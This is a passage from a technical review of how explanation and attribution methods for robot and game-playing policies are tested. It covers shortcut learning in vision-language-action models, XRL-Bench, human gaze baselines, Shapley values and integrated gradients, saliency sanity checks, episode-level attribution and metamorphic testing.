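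The researchers also trained versions with parts of the method removed. All figures below are percentages.

| Version | Success, training views | Success, new middle view | Success, swapped views | Shortcut degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VLA | 68 | 22 | 0 | 73 |
| Plain VLA, more varied training images | 82 | 10 | 2 | 69 |
| Entangled baseline (predicts features of an ordinary video encoder) | 76 | 24 | 0 | 65 |
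| DILL without the penalised scene summary | 60 | 44 | 44 | 6 |
| DILL without prediction of the future | 50 | 62 | 62 | 3 |
| Full DILL | 66 | 62 | 58 | 5 |

Under a swapped view, the plain VLA never completed the commanded task, and in 73% of cases it performed a task that matched the view instead. Adding varied images gave the highest success rate in training conditions, 82%, but barely reduced this shortcut. An evaluator who chose by success under familiar views would have picked a policy that follows the camera view rather than the command.

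The version without prediction did slightly better under swapped views than the full method, 62% against 58%, and had a slightly lower shortcut degree. So predicting the future is not what removes the shortcut in this test. Prediction does help in the training conditions, where it raises success from 50% to 66%. Kim and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from a test on a physical robot, in which they swapped the pairing of target colour and camera view. The plain VLA followed the command in 29.7% of trials and took the shortcut in 47.2%. DILL followed the command in 80.2% of trials, and a version that encoded the present instead of the future followed it in 83.3%. Neither took the shortcut in any trial.

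A low shortcut degree does not establish that a policy acts for sound reasons. In the simulated test, full DILL completed the commanded task in 58% of attempts and did the wrong task in 5%, so more than a third failed in some other way. The method also covers only visual conditions. The researchers list other possible shortcuts, including the scene's initial state, the layout of objects, the wording of instructions and the demonstrator's habits. They add that a background pattern may be irrelevant in one setting but part of the task in another, so removing such information everywhere can lower performance.

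The experiment's six versions could also be used to test explanation methods, though that was not its purpose. The behavioural test shows that three rely strongly on the camera view and three hardly rely on it. A researcher could apply an explanation method to all six without knowing these results and see whether it separates the two groups.

### Benchmarks that score explanations

A more common way to test explanation methods is to run several of them on standard tasks and score the results. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built at the games company NetEase, does this on six tasks. Four describe the state as a list of numbers: CartPole, LunarLander, Flappy Bird, and Dunk City Dynasty, a commercial basketball game with 520 state variables and 52 possible actions. The other two, Pong and Breakout, use images. The researchers trained an agent for each task and compared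 seven attribution methods on the numerical tasks and five on the image tasks.

Four of their five metrics measure fidelity, their word for faithfulness:

- AIM replaces the features that a method ranks as most important with zeros and records how often the agent's action stays the same. Low is good.
- AUM does the same to the least important features. High is good.
- PGI adds a little random noise to the most important features and measures the average change in the network's output, E[|f(x) − f(x′)|]. High is good.
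- PGU does this to the least important features. Low is good.

The fifth metric, relative input stability, divides the relative change in an explanation by the relative change in the input and takes the largest ratio among nearby inputs. A low value means similar states get similar explanations. The metric cannot measure correctness, because a method that gave every state the same scores would be perfectly stable.

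The fidelity metrics can disagree. On CartPole, the researchers' own method, TabularSHAP, was the best of the seven by masking, with an AIM of 0.134 and an AUM of 0.960. But it failed the noise test, because adding noise to the features it ranked as important changed the output by 0.452, less than the 0.522 change from adding noise to the unimportant ones. GradientSHAP, which uses the network's gradients, did worse by masking (0.268 and 0.827) and much better by noise (0.655 and 0.312). On Flappy Bird, six of the seven methods failed the masking test, because zeroing their important features left more decisions unchanged than zeroing their unimportant ones.

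Xiong and colleagues attribute TabularSHAP's average noise scores to the uncertainty that perturbation introduces. Masking causes a different problem in CartPole, where a pole angle of zero means that the pole is upright, so setting the angle to zero gives the agent false information instead of removing information. The scoring was also somewhat lenient, because the benchmark ranks features once by signed score and once by absolute score, then keeps whichever ranking gives the method the better result.

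Pong shows the limits of the benchmark most clearly. Across the five methods, AIM ranges from 0.111 to 0.148 and AUM from 0.148 to 0.169. An agent choosing at random among the six actions would match its original choice about 0.167 of the time. So whichever pixels the researchers masked, the agent's choices bore little relation to its original ones, and the metric could hardly separate good explanations from bad ones. The scores also would not reveal an agent that follows the opponent's paddle, because none of the metrics depends on what a good player should watch.

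That omission is also an advantage, because one could compute the metrics for an insertion policy without a reference solution. XRL-Bench tests faithfulness imperfectly and does not test soundness, even though people know the right reasons for most of its tasks.

In the case study by Xiong and colleagues, an explanation method helped engineers find a programming error, but they investigated only because they knew how experts play. In the fighting game Naraka: Bladepoint, expert players follow a basic attack directly with a special skill, but the trained bots tended to attack twice before using it. According to TabularSHAP, the main reason was an input that marked the skill as unavailable. The engineers traced this to an error in which the game did not register that a bot was still on the ground after an attack. After they fixed it, the bots learned the combination.

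### Human gaze as a standard

People cannot always explain how they do a task, but a camera can record where they look while doing it. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used such recordings as a standard for judging agents in six Atari games.

The human data came from expert players who played almost frame by frame, because eye movements at normal speed were rushed and inaccurate. A network trained on this data predicted where a person would look in any game image, including in situations that only agents get into. To find out what an agent attended to, the researchers blurred the image around one location at a time and measured the change in the numbers from which the agent computes its choice. A larger change meant that the location mattered more. They then compared the agent's attention map with the predicted human one,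 using a correlation and a second measure that penalises an agent only for neglecting places where people look.

The average correlation with human attention was 0.170 for untrained networks and 0.320 after training. Within a game, the correlation between an agent's similarity to people and its score over the course of training averaged 0.813. When maps of motion alone replaced the human attention maps, the figure was 0.404. The relation was weaker across agents trained with other algorithms, with an average correlation of 0.631.

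Comparing agents' attention with people's also helped to sort failures. The researchers collected the frames just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game, the agents' attention in these frames was less like people's than usual, and in one example the agent did not attend to an enemy that the model of human attention picked out. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agents' attention was more like people's than usual, and in one frame the agent attended to the ghost and ran into it anyway.

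The Ms. Pac-Man result shows that looking in the right place is not enough for acting well, and it is not necessary either. Guo and colleagues treat human gaze as a sufficient but not a necessary sign that something matters, because people keep some things in memory and attend to others without looking at them. Their agents generally attended to more of the screen than people did. When they raised the discount factor to 0.9999, an agent in Breakout attended to the number of remaining lives, which people rarely look at. Tracking lives is reasonable over a long horizon, although these agents played poorly overall.

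Even the claim that gaze is sufficient depends on the person's body and senses. A person inserting a peg looks at the hole, but a robot with a force sensor might slide the peg across the plate until it drops in, without using the image of the hole. Its strategy would be sound, but its gaze score would be poor. If the mark is printed beside the hole, the map of a controller that follows the mark will cover much the same area as a person's gaze. Gaze is also a particularly poor record of skill in contact tasks, because much of what guides a person is felt through the hand.

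The rise in similarity during training is weaker evidence than the high correlations suggest, since any two quantities that improve with training will correlate. The motion comparison reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. Guo and colleagues recommend using departures from human gaze to form hypotheses, which a researcher then tests by changing the state of the game. Used this way, gaze is like a partial oracle in software testing, except that even a clear result may be wrong.

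### From the proxy to the task of interest

Suppose a method has passed its proxy tests, and an evaluator applies it to a peg policy. It reports no shortcut. How much should that reassure anyone? Let p be the probability, before the report, that the policy relies on a shortcut, s the method's sensitivity and q its specificity. The probability that there is a shortcut after all is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)q).

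Suppose the prior probability p that the controller relies on a shortcut is 0.3, and the method detects 90% of shortcuts and clears 90% of controllers that don't use one. A report that finds no shortcut then lowers the probability to about 0.05. If the method's sensitivity is 0.9 on the proxy tasks but only 0.3 on peg insertion, with the same false-alarm rate, the probability falls only to 0.25. The proxy tests don't measure sensitivity on peg insertion. Finding 20 of 20 planted shortcuts supports a sensitivity of at least 86% with 95% confidence, but only if the shortcuts in the target task are of the same kind as the planted ones. More proxy trials would reduce the statistical error but wouldn't show whether that condition holds.

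Among other things, a proxy task has to match the real task in the form of its input. The gradient methods that Bilodeau and colleagues tested sometimes did well on tabular data but not on images, and XRL-Bench shows that results can differ even between two tasks with numerical inputs. Ranked by AIM, TabularLIME came second of seven methods on the basketball game, almost level with the best, and last on CartPole. If a method's rank does not carry over from one game to another, a high rank in games is a poor reason to trust it on a robot with cameras and a force sensor.

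The cue in the proxy task also has to be similar in kind to the one the real policy might use. An opponent's paddle, a position in a level and a camera angle are all visible in a single image, but a shortcut in an insertion policy might lie in timing. If the peg always met the rim about two seconds into the demonstrations, a policy could learn to tilt it at two seconds, whether or not the peg had touched anything. A method that scores regions of a single image can't represent this shortcut, even if it did well on Pong.

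Finally, the cue must relate to the task in a similar way in the proxy and the real task. Any dependence on the ink mark is a fault, but contact tasks contain many cues that are partly relevant. A rise in sideways force may indicate jamming in one position and normal sliding in another. A method that detects whether a policy uses force would not necessarily show whether the policy uses it well.

These gaps follow from what makes a task usable as a proxy. Someone must be able to state the right reasons, which is easiest when a few visible, separate variables decide the outcome, and those properties also make a shortcut easy to find. Tasks without a reference solution tend to have the opposite properties, so passing easy proxies gives a method the weakest support on the tasks experts understand least. Adding more games of the same sort would not help. Failing an easy proxy is more informative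 than passing one. If importance maps do not reveal that a Pong agent depends on its opponent's paddle, there is little reason to expect them to reveal subtler dependence in a harder task.

Some evidence suggests that results can carry over between more similar tasks. Kim and colleagues compared DILL with the plain VLA trained on the same varied images, first on ordinary LIBERO tasks and then on versions with altered cameras, lighting, backgrounds and sensor noise. DILL scored 81.6% and the plain VLA 82.0% on the ordinary tasks, but on the altered versions DILL averaged 69.1% and the plain VLA 38.2%. DILL had also done better on the planted-shortcut test. However, the comparison covers only two policies, and the alterations resemble those on which DILL's encoders were trained.

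The gap is smallest when the researcher plants the shortcut in the target task itself. The researcher needs to know of a cue that should not matter, but not how to insert a peg. One could train some policies on plates whose mark is always level with the hole, and others on plates whose mark is placed at random. Moving the mark would show which policies follow it, and one could then test whether the explanation method identifies them. The same approach can work for senses other than vision. In simulation, for example, an engineer could add a slight bias towards the hole to every force reading during training, then remove or reverse it.

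Such a test uses the same robot, network, sensors and physics as the real problem, but it measures sensitivity only to cues that somebody thought to plant. A shortcut that arises on its own, such as the habit of tilting at two seconds, may be harder to find than a planted one, because nobody chose it for being easy to recognise and remove.

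## Measuring which inputs drive the controller's actions

An evaluator has to think of a cue before planting or moving it. Attribution methods instead score every input for its contribution to the action, so they can reveal one that nobody suspected. But the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues shows that two popular kinds of score can mislead evaluators about how changing an input affects the action.

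### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Explanation methods such as SHAP treat the inputs as players and the action as the proceeds. Input i receives the score

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i, with |S| the number of inputs in the group. The term v(S) is the policy's expected action when only the inputs in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in that expectation when input i is also revealed. The first bracket is a weight equal to the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. (The exclamation mark means factorial, as in 3! = 3 × 2 × 1.) The score is therefore the average change in the expected action when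 input i is revealed, if the inputs are revealed one at a time in random order.

A neural network cannot run with inputs missing, so a method has to fill them in, and the Shapley formula does not specify how. Marginal Shapley values, the usual kind, take the missing inputs from other recorded scenes, regardless of the known inputs. Suppose a policy follows only the hole, f(h, m) = h, where h and m are the offsets of the hole and the mark from their average positions on the training plates, so both average 0. On the current plate, h = m = 2 cm. With neither offset known, the expected action is 0. Learning the hole's offset raises it to 2 cm, whether or not the mark's offset is known, and learning the mark's offset never changes it. The hole therefore gets a score of 2 and the mark a score of 0, which is correct because the policy ignores the mark.

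Conditional Shapley values fill in the unknown inputs only with values that could have occurred together with the known ones. In training the mark was always level with the hole, so m = 2 implies h = 2, and vice versa. Whichever input comes first therefore accounts for the whole 2 cm, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orderings, so each scores 1, even though the mark does not influence this policy's action. The policy that follows only the mark also gets scores of 1 and 1, so conditional values do not distinguish the two policies.

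Causal Shapley values replace the inference with an intervention. They use v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], where do, Judea Pearl's notation for interventions, means that someone sets the inputs in S to their current values instead of observing them there. If one tool stamps both the hole and the mark, setting the mark's position by hand does not move the hole, and the scores match the marginal ones. But if a worker finds the hole first and prints the mark beside it, moving the hole also moves the mark. The hole then gets a score of 1 for the policy that follows only the mark, because the hole's position influences the action through the mark.

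| Version of the Shapley value | Policy follows the hole: scores of hole, mark | Policy follows the mark: scores of hole, mark |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Conditional | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Causal, one tool stamps both | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Causal, worker prints the mark beside the hole | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A causal Shapley value also counts the indirect influence of one input through another. This helps identify what in the world influences the robot's actions. It can mislead someone who wants to know which inputs the network responds to, because a hole that the policy ignores can still receive half the credit. The user also has to supply a causal structure, which nobody may be able to specify for a contact task.

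The marginal version gets these simple cases right by running the policy on a plate with its hole at 0 and its mark at 2 cm. Training included no such plate, so a real network's response to it is partly accidental. The response is still worth knowing, because a misprinted plate could occur. For other inputs, filling in values creates situations that can never occur, as the lever studies below show.

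### Integrated gradients

The gradient, the rate at which the action changes with a slight change in one input, can be zero for an input that matters a great deal. If a policy pushes harder as the measured force rises, up to a limit, then at the limit a slightly different reading changes nothing, although the reading is the reason for the hard push. Integrated Gradients deals with this by adding up gradients along a path:

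IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα.

Here x is the current input, and x̄ is a baseline input representing the absence of information, often all zeros. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point of measurement moves in a straight line from the baseline to the current input. The fraction is the gradient of the action f with respect to input i at that point. For the peg policy a = w·h + (1 − w)·m, with the plate and baseline as before, the gradients are w and 1 − w everywhere on the path, so the hole scores 2w and the mark 2(1 − w). When the policy follows only the hole (w = 1), the scores are again 2 and 0.

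Integrated Gradients takes little computation because a few dozen gradients are enough to approximate the integral. Exact Shapley values for 20 inputs require v(S) for 2²⁰ groups, about a million, so practical Shapley methods also approximate. Both methods give a score of zero to an input that stays at its baseline value, however strongly the policy would respond if that input changed.

### Scores for a lever-pulling arm

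The first lever study by Remman and Lekkas illustrates these choices on a real robot. Their policy had 20 inputs and four outputs. The inputs were the angles and velocities of the arm's joints, the position of the lever's base relative to the arm's base, the distance from the gripper to the lever's base, and the lever's current and desired angles. They trained the policy in a fast simulator, continued training in a slower, more accurate one, and then ran it on the real arm for five episodes without further training. They used four episodes as the background data from which SHAP fills in missing inputs, and applied SHAP to every step of the remaining one.

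The lever's two angles scored high, as did the distances from the gripper to the lever. The researchers judged each score by asking whether a sensible controller would need that input. An arm could hardly bring the lever to its target without knowing both angles, and the distances help locate the gripper relative to the lever. The joint angles' low scores failed this test, since three of the four outputs are changes in those angles.

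Remman and Lekkas had good reason to doubt SHAP's assumption that inputs are independent. The joint angles and the position of the lever's base together determine the distance from gripper to lever. If SHAP keeps the measured distance but fills in joint angles from another moment, the policy receives a distance that contradicts the joint angles. The robot can never be in that state, so the policy's response to it doesn't affect whether the robot succeeds, but SHAP still counts that response when scoring the inputs.

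The paper does not discuss a further effect of this set-up. In the real experiments, the lever's base was fixed to the same board as the arm, and its position entered the policy as a constant. An input that has the same value in the background data and in the explained episode must score zero. But the base's position varied between simulated training episodes, so the policy may have relied heavily on that input. A reader of the scores could wrongly conclude that the policy ignores where the lever stands.

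The episode that most needed explaining was the second, in which the arm pushed the lever too far, tried to correct the error and grasped the lever's base instead of its handle. Remman and Lekkas applied SHAP to the first episode and put the second in the background data. They add that people often want to know why a system did one thing rather than another, which a list of contributions does not show.

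In the follow-up, Remman and colleagues reduced the inputs to eight and compared marginal with causal scores at three moments from 15 real episodes, one during a push, one at a grasp and one during a pull. Their causal ordering placed the joint angles first, then the gripper's opening and its distances from the lever, and finally the lever's current angle. During the push, the gripper's opening had little effect on the joint movements under either method. During the pull, the distances made up more than half of the total marginal score for three of the four outputs, while the joint angles had higher causal than marginal scores.

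At the moment of grasping, the causal version gave the lever's current angle the lowest score overall. The researchers call this curious, because the controller needs the lever's position to grasp it. They suspect that the method passed some of the credit to variables earlier in the ordering. The ordering may be wrong for this moment. It treats the arm as a cause of the lever's angle, which is right while the arm pushes or pulls the lever. Before contact, the lever's angle influences the arm instead, because the policy steers the arm towards the lever. A single fixed ordering cannot describe both periods, and such changes are common in contact tasks.

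Causal scores matched intuition better for the joint angles and worse for the lever's angle, so the comparison has no clear winner even when judged by intuition. Neither study changed an input on the robot to test whether the scores predicted the effect.

### Heatmaps for reaching, insertion and door opening

When the input is a camera image, an attribution method scores every pixel, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap, or saliency map. Kim and Choi (2023), in *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations*, made such maps for policies that turn an image and joint readings into motor torques. They used relevance propagation, which works backwards from the network's output, layer by layer. It divides each node's share of the output among the nodes that fed it, in proportion to their contributions, until the shares reach the pixels and joint readings.

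The method came from image classification, where inputs and outputs can all be positive. Joint readings and torques are often negative, so Kim and Choi flipped the signs of negative values and of the connected weights before propagating. They also weighted each motor by how far its torque alone would move the gripper. In simulation, they studied a two-joint arm reaching for a target and seven-joint arms inserting a peg and opening a door with a hook. They also had a real Baxter robot touch its own left hand with a block held in its right hand.

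In the simulated reaching task, all but two of the relevant image points lay on the target. In peg insertion, a point on top of the desk scored highly. In door opening, the highest-scoring points had no apparent connection to the task. Yet the robot completed every task. Kim and Choi conclude that policies rely more on irrelevant image features as tasks get more complex, and that they can succeed without attending to relevant ones.

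The first conclusion rests on three simulated tasks and on the researchers' own view of what is relevant. The maps may also exaggerate the role of the odd points, because two of the three methods implicitly multiply the gradient by the input, and the researchers did the same explicitly for the third. A point on a motionless desk, whose image coordinates never change, can score highly under such a method even though it only adds a fixed offset to the torque. Its Shapley value, with recorded scenes as background, would be zero. If the odd points are of this kind, that would explain why the policy still succeeds, but the offset could cause errors if someone moved the desk or the camera. An evaluator could test this by moving them.

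Averaged over an episode, the image accounted for about 60% of relevance in peg insertion and the joint readings for 40%, while in door opening the image accounted for only about 30%. The changes over time are more informative. In every task, the image's share started high and then fell, while the share of joint positions rose. Kim and Choi attribute this to the training method, which pulled each policy towards a few planned trajectories, one for each of its starting conditions. The image identifies which trajectory applies, and after that the joint positions are enough to continue it. If that is right, the controller inserts the peg partly by following a memorized trajectory, which works as long as the hole doesn't move after the arm starts.

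The researchers also moved the target mid-episode to a random place between the ones used in training. The relevance of joint positions immediately dropped, while the relevance of the image and joint velocities rose. Joint positions regained their relevance after several steps. So the image still mattered, even late in an episode.

### Whether the maps respond to the network at all

Kim and Choi acknowledge that nobody knows the true relevance of an input to a network. They ran three methods of estimating it and treated agreement among them as a check. Their agreement is reassuring only if each method responds to what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two ways to test this for image classifiers without knowing the right explanation.

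The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and moving towards the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change. The second test trains a network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of the labels. These labels are unrelated to the images' content, so the maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

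Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which passes only positive signals backward through the network, produced maps that hardly changed when the weights were randomized. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without a trained network. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The ranking of its signed scores lost all similarity to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible through several more stages, so a person judging by eye could have mistaken the map of a randomized network for a sensible explanation.

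Kim and Choi used Guided Backpropagation and two forms of relevance propagation. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), maps from a related form of relevance propagation still showed the outline of a bird in the input image after the weights in several blocks of the network were randomized. Agreement between Kim and Choi's three methods may therefore partly reflect the shared input image, which makes it weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements.

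Later work questioned the tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result of the first test depends on the images. If an image contains only one object, even a poor network's map is likely to fall on it. On images built with two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the decisive object, and their maps were clearly different from those of a random network. Both methods passed, so the tests gave no reason to prefer either. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the original tests and found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified do respond to random weights. For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation fell close to zero after only the last layer was randomised.

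The replies weaken the case against Guided Backpropagation more than the case for testing. A plate with a hole and a mark resembles the two-object images, so the reply's results may be the better guide to manipulation scenes. An engineer can also run the randomisation test on the actual robot policy, without an expert or a robot. But passing the test shows only that a method's maps depend on the network's weights, and those maps can still misrepresent what the policy would do if the mark moved.

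Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims in 11 of them that relied on saliency maps. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. One claim about a diving game was that the agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and no obvious experiment could disprove this.

Atrey and colleagues' leading example is Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Good agents often open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball through it to the bricks behind. A saliency map that highlights the tunnel seems to confirm that the agent aims there. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall to move the tunnel to the other side, and in another version mirrored the ball and paddle too. The highlighting did not appear at the new tunnel in either version. They took this as evidence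 against the claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels in general.

The test is hard to interpret by itself. The map may have failed to follow the tunnel because the agent had no general habit of aiming at tunnels, or because the map was a poor record of what the agent does. Recording where the agent sends the ball would help to separate these explanations. Still, the test has an important advantage over methods that compute their maps by blurring or masking pixels. It changes the game's state, so it avoids creating images that the game could never show. The equivalent for a robot is to move the mark on the plate instead of blurring the pixels around it.

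### Testing the scores by retraining

In *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested their scores more rigorously than the other robot studies did. They used the scores to choose inputs, trained new policies on those inputs and measured how well the policies performed. Their simulated four-legged robot, a model of the dog-sized A1, learned to get up after a fall, trot and bound. Like manipulation, these skills depend on contact.

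The original policies received 64 numbers from nine types of signal: joint positions, velocities and torques, the position and the linear and angular velocity of the body, the direction of gravity relative to the body, and the position and ground contact of the feet. At every step, Yu and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients for each number, using a baseline of zero and 25 points along the path. They took absolute values and summed them over the outputs. Then they subtracted the overall average, set negative results to zero, and summed over time to get each signal type's share of the total.

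Joint positions, gravity direction and the two body velocities together accounted for about 80% of the importance, though subtracting the average makes the distribution look more concentrated than the raw scores would. The ranking was much the same across repeated training runs, on ground with bumps of up to 3 cm, and at different gait frequencies. It varied by skill in a sensible way: only joint positions and gravity direction ranked as key for getting up, while trotting added the body's linear velocity and bounding added both its linear and angular velocity.

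The researchers then trained policies with only the key signals for each skill. These policies reached 94.7% of the original performance for getting up, 99.1% for trotting and 93.7% for bounding, averaged over five measures such as speed, torque and body height. Policies trained on the five low-ranking types of signal reached only 11.7% of the original forward speed in trotting and 5.9% in bounding. The four key types of signal were also enough for learning two new gaits, pacing and galloping. When the researchers threw a simulated 10 kg box at the robot or scattered rubble under it, the policies with key signals achieved 96% to 101% of the performance of policies with the full set of signals.

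Testing the scores did not require an expert to specify how a robot dog should trot, because speed and heading can be measured without knowing the right gait. If the scores are right, a new policy can do without the low-ranking inputs but not without the high-ranking ones. Retraining also avoids a weakness of blanking out inputs, which gives a finished network data unlike anything it has seen. A new network learns from the start to work with only the inputs it is given.

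The full policies began their training episodes in random poses, while the policies with key signals began in a small set of poses that the researchers had designed for each skill, drawing on how animals move. Some of the good results may be due to those poses rather than the choice of signals. Designing the poses also brought back some expert knowledge.

The ranking left out one input. For trotting and bounding, the network also received a clock, two numbers that encode the position within the gait cycle, and it could not learn a cyclic motion without them. When Yu and colleagues included the clock, it accounted for 28% of the importance in trotting and 38% in bounding, more than any sensor signal. They suggest that the clock may explain why foot contact scored low. On the ground they simulated, the feet land on schedule, so the clock carries much of the same information as foot contact.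 On soft or muddy ground, which the study did not include, a policy that relied on the clock might step at the wrong time. The low score therefore applies to these policies in these conditions, and a robot built without contact sensors because of it might walk poorly on other ground.

In the peg example, if one new policy were trained on the mark alone and another on the hole alone, both with plates from the old tool, both would succeed, whichever cue the first policy followed. Retraining shows which inputs are enough to learn the task under the training conditions, not which inputs the first policy used, and still less whether they were good ones to use. The study contains a hint of this. One policy trained to get up with only the low-ranking signals performed about as well as the others, although training succeeded much less often. Those signals evidently contained enough information for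 the skill, but it was harder to learn from them.

### Scoring inputs by the outcome of the episode

All the scores so far concern single actions. But a robot's actions change what it senses next, so a small error may grow over an episode, and a large one may disappear once the robot corrects it. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) therefore computes Shapley values for the success of whole episodes. It studies OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that outputs eight actions at a time, on 30 simulated tasks from LIBERO.

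For each task, the researchers recorded one successful episode and divided it into three to six phases at the points where the robot's movement changed sharply. The policy has four kinds of input: a fixed camera, a wrist camera, the robot's own state and the written instruction. Each kind of input in each phase is a block, and the blocks are the players in Shapley's formula. To remove a block, they replaced the camera image or robot state with an average one, or the instruction with empty text, during that phase. They then reran the episode from the start, so later observations reflected the effects of the removal. The value v(S) is the probability of success when only the blocks in S are intact.

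Estimating the scores takes many episodes. With five phases there are 20 blocks, and the researchers used 128 random orderings, which comes to 2,688 episodes for one task. On artificial problems with known Shapley values, that number of orderings gave an average error below 0.03. Running that many episodes would be hard on a physical robot, particularly in contact tasks where failed attempts damage parts.

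In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important kind of input changed from one phase to the next. In tasks that differed in their goal, for example, the instruction mattered most in the early phases, and the wrist camera and the robot's own state mattered more later on. A single score for each input over the whole episode would have hidden these changes.

The researchers checked the rankings with two common tests of faithfulness. The deletion test replaces the highest-ranked blocks and measures how much success drops. The insertion test starts with every block replaced, restores only the highest-ranked ones and measures how much success returns. The researchers ran both tests with one to five blocks, and higher scores are better.

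| Ranking of the blocks by | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values over whole episodes (IMPACT-VLA) | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Shapley values within one phase at a time | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Loss of success when replacing one block | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Chance | 0.278 | 0.005 |

On both tests, the full method beat the ranking by immediate change in the action, and the confidence intervals for the difference excluded zero. An input's effect on the outcome is therefore a better guide to what the robot needs than its effect on the next action. The evidence for the full Shapley calculation is weaker. Replacing one block at a time did nearly as well on the deletion test with far less computation, and the difference between the full method and the version that treats each phase separately was not statistically clear.

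The insertion scores are low for every method, and Kim and Park use them only to compare rankings. The robot rarely succeeded with at most five of 12 to 24 blocks intact. It may need most of its inputs most of the time, or the network may handle the average images poorly because it never saw such images in training. Yu and colleagues' policies could work with a few signals because they were trained on only those signals. The ranking was fairly stable when Kim and Park replaced the average image with a grey, blurred or noisy one, with rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.82, but these images are all unfamiliar to the network too.

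Testing inputs one at a time can understate their contributions, because a later input can partly make up for a missing earlier one. For pairs of blocks that seemed to overlap, replacing the earlier block raised the average contribution of the later one from 0.025 to 0.082. In a check on the overlapping pairs that held up best, the later input often helped rescue the task without returning the gripper to its original path. An evaluator who used the recorded episode as the reference solution would have counted those successes as errors.

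The evidence covers one policy in simulation and one recorded success per task. The blocks are also too coarse to show whether the policy's reasons are sound. A policy that follows the hole and one that follows the mark both need the camera while the peg approaches the plate, so the camera would score high for both in that phase. Distinguishing them would require using objects in the scene as the players, and someone would have to decide which objects to include.

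## Changing the scene or the instruction and watching the robot

An evaluator can also move an object and run the policy again. The evaluator needs some expectation about the robot's behavior in the changed scene, although nobody can specify the right motion for either scene. Software testers have long had a method for testing programs whose correct output nobody knows.

### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing compares two runs of a program, so it doesn't need a correct answer to check against. Suppose a program looks for lesions in medical images, and nobody knows whether it has found them all. If a tester attaches a separate region to the edge of an image, the program should still find every lesion it found before. If one disappears, something is probably wrong. Testers call the original input the source test case, the altered input the follow-up, and the expected link between the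 two outputs a metamorphic relation.

Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, applied this method to VLAs in simulation. They run a policy on a scene and an instruction and record the gripper's path. Then they change one thing, run the policy again, and check whether the distance between the two paths is one the relation allows.

They measure it with the Fréchet distance, which dates from 1906. Imagine a person walking along one path and a dog along the other, joined by a leash. Both may change speed or stop, but neither may turn back. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash with which both can get from start to finish:

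d_F(A, B) = min over σ, ρ of max over t of ‖A(σ(t)) − B(ρ(t))‖.

Here σ and ρ are the schedules on which the person and the dog move along paths A and B, and the distance is the largest gap between them when the schedules are chosen to make that gap as small as possible. If a robot takes the same route at half the speed, the distance between the two runs is zero. A single detour counts in full, however short it is, because the distance depends only on the largest gap. If the robot stands still in one run, the distance is measured from where it stands to the farthest point on the other path.

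The researchers defined five relations, where δ is a tolerance.

| Relation | Change | Expected distance between the paths |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "Pick the apple" becomes "Grab the apple" | At most δ |
| Extra object | An irrelevant object appears away from the target | At most δ |
| Brightness | The light changes slightly | At most δ |
| Negation | "Pick the apple" becomes "Don't pick the apple" | At least δ |
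| Moved target | The target object moves by Δp | Between α‖Δp‖ and β‖Δp‖ |

The last relation has two bounds because a robot's joints may not let its path shift by exactly as much as the target. The paper gives no values for α and β, so this example uses 0.5 and 1.5. If a plate moves 6 cm to the right and 8 cm away from the robot, it moves √(6² + 8²) = 10 cm in total, and the relation allows a distance of 5 to 15 cm between the old and new paths. If the gripper travels in a straight line from the same starting point to the hole in both runs, the distance is 10 cm and the relation holds. A policy that repeats its old path has a distance of 0 and breaks the relation. So does a policy that strays 20 cm from its old path, even to avoid an obstacle.

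This relation does not reveal whether the policy follows the hole or the mark, because both move with the plate. To separate them, the tester has to move the hole alone. If the hole moves 10 cm, the aim of a policy with weight w on the hole shifts by 10w cm, so every policy with w of at least 0.5 meets the relation's lower bound of 5 cm. But at w = 0.5 the peg misses the hole by 5 cm, so a lower bound loose enough to allow for the robot's joints is too loose to check an insertion.

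### Results for five VLAs

Valle and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0, SpatialVLA, GR00T-N1.5 and EO-1 on two simulated robots. The four tasks were picking up an object, moving one object near another, putting one on another and putting one inside another. The researchers kept only the 1,864 source cases in which the robot passed the benchmark's end-state check. Applying the five relations to each case gave 9,320 follow-ups. EO-1, the most successful policy, supplied 728 source cases and OpenVLA only 116, so the totals mostly reflect the more successful policies.

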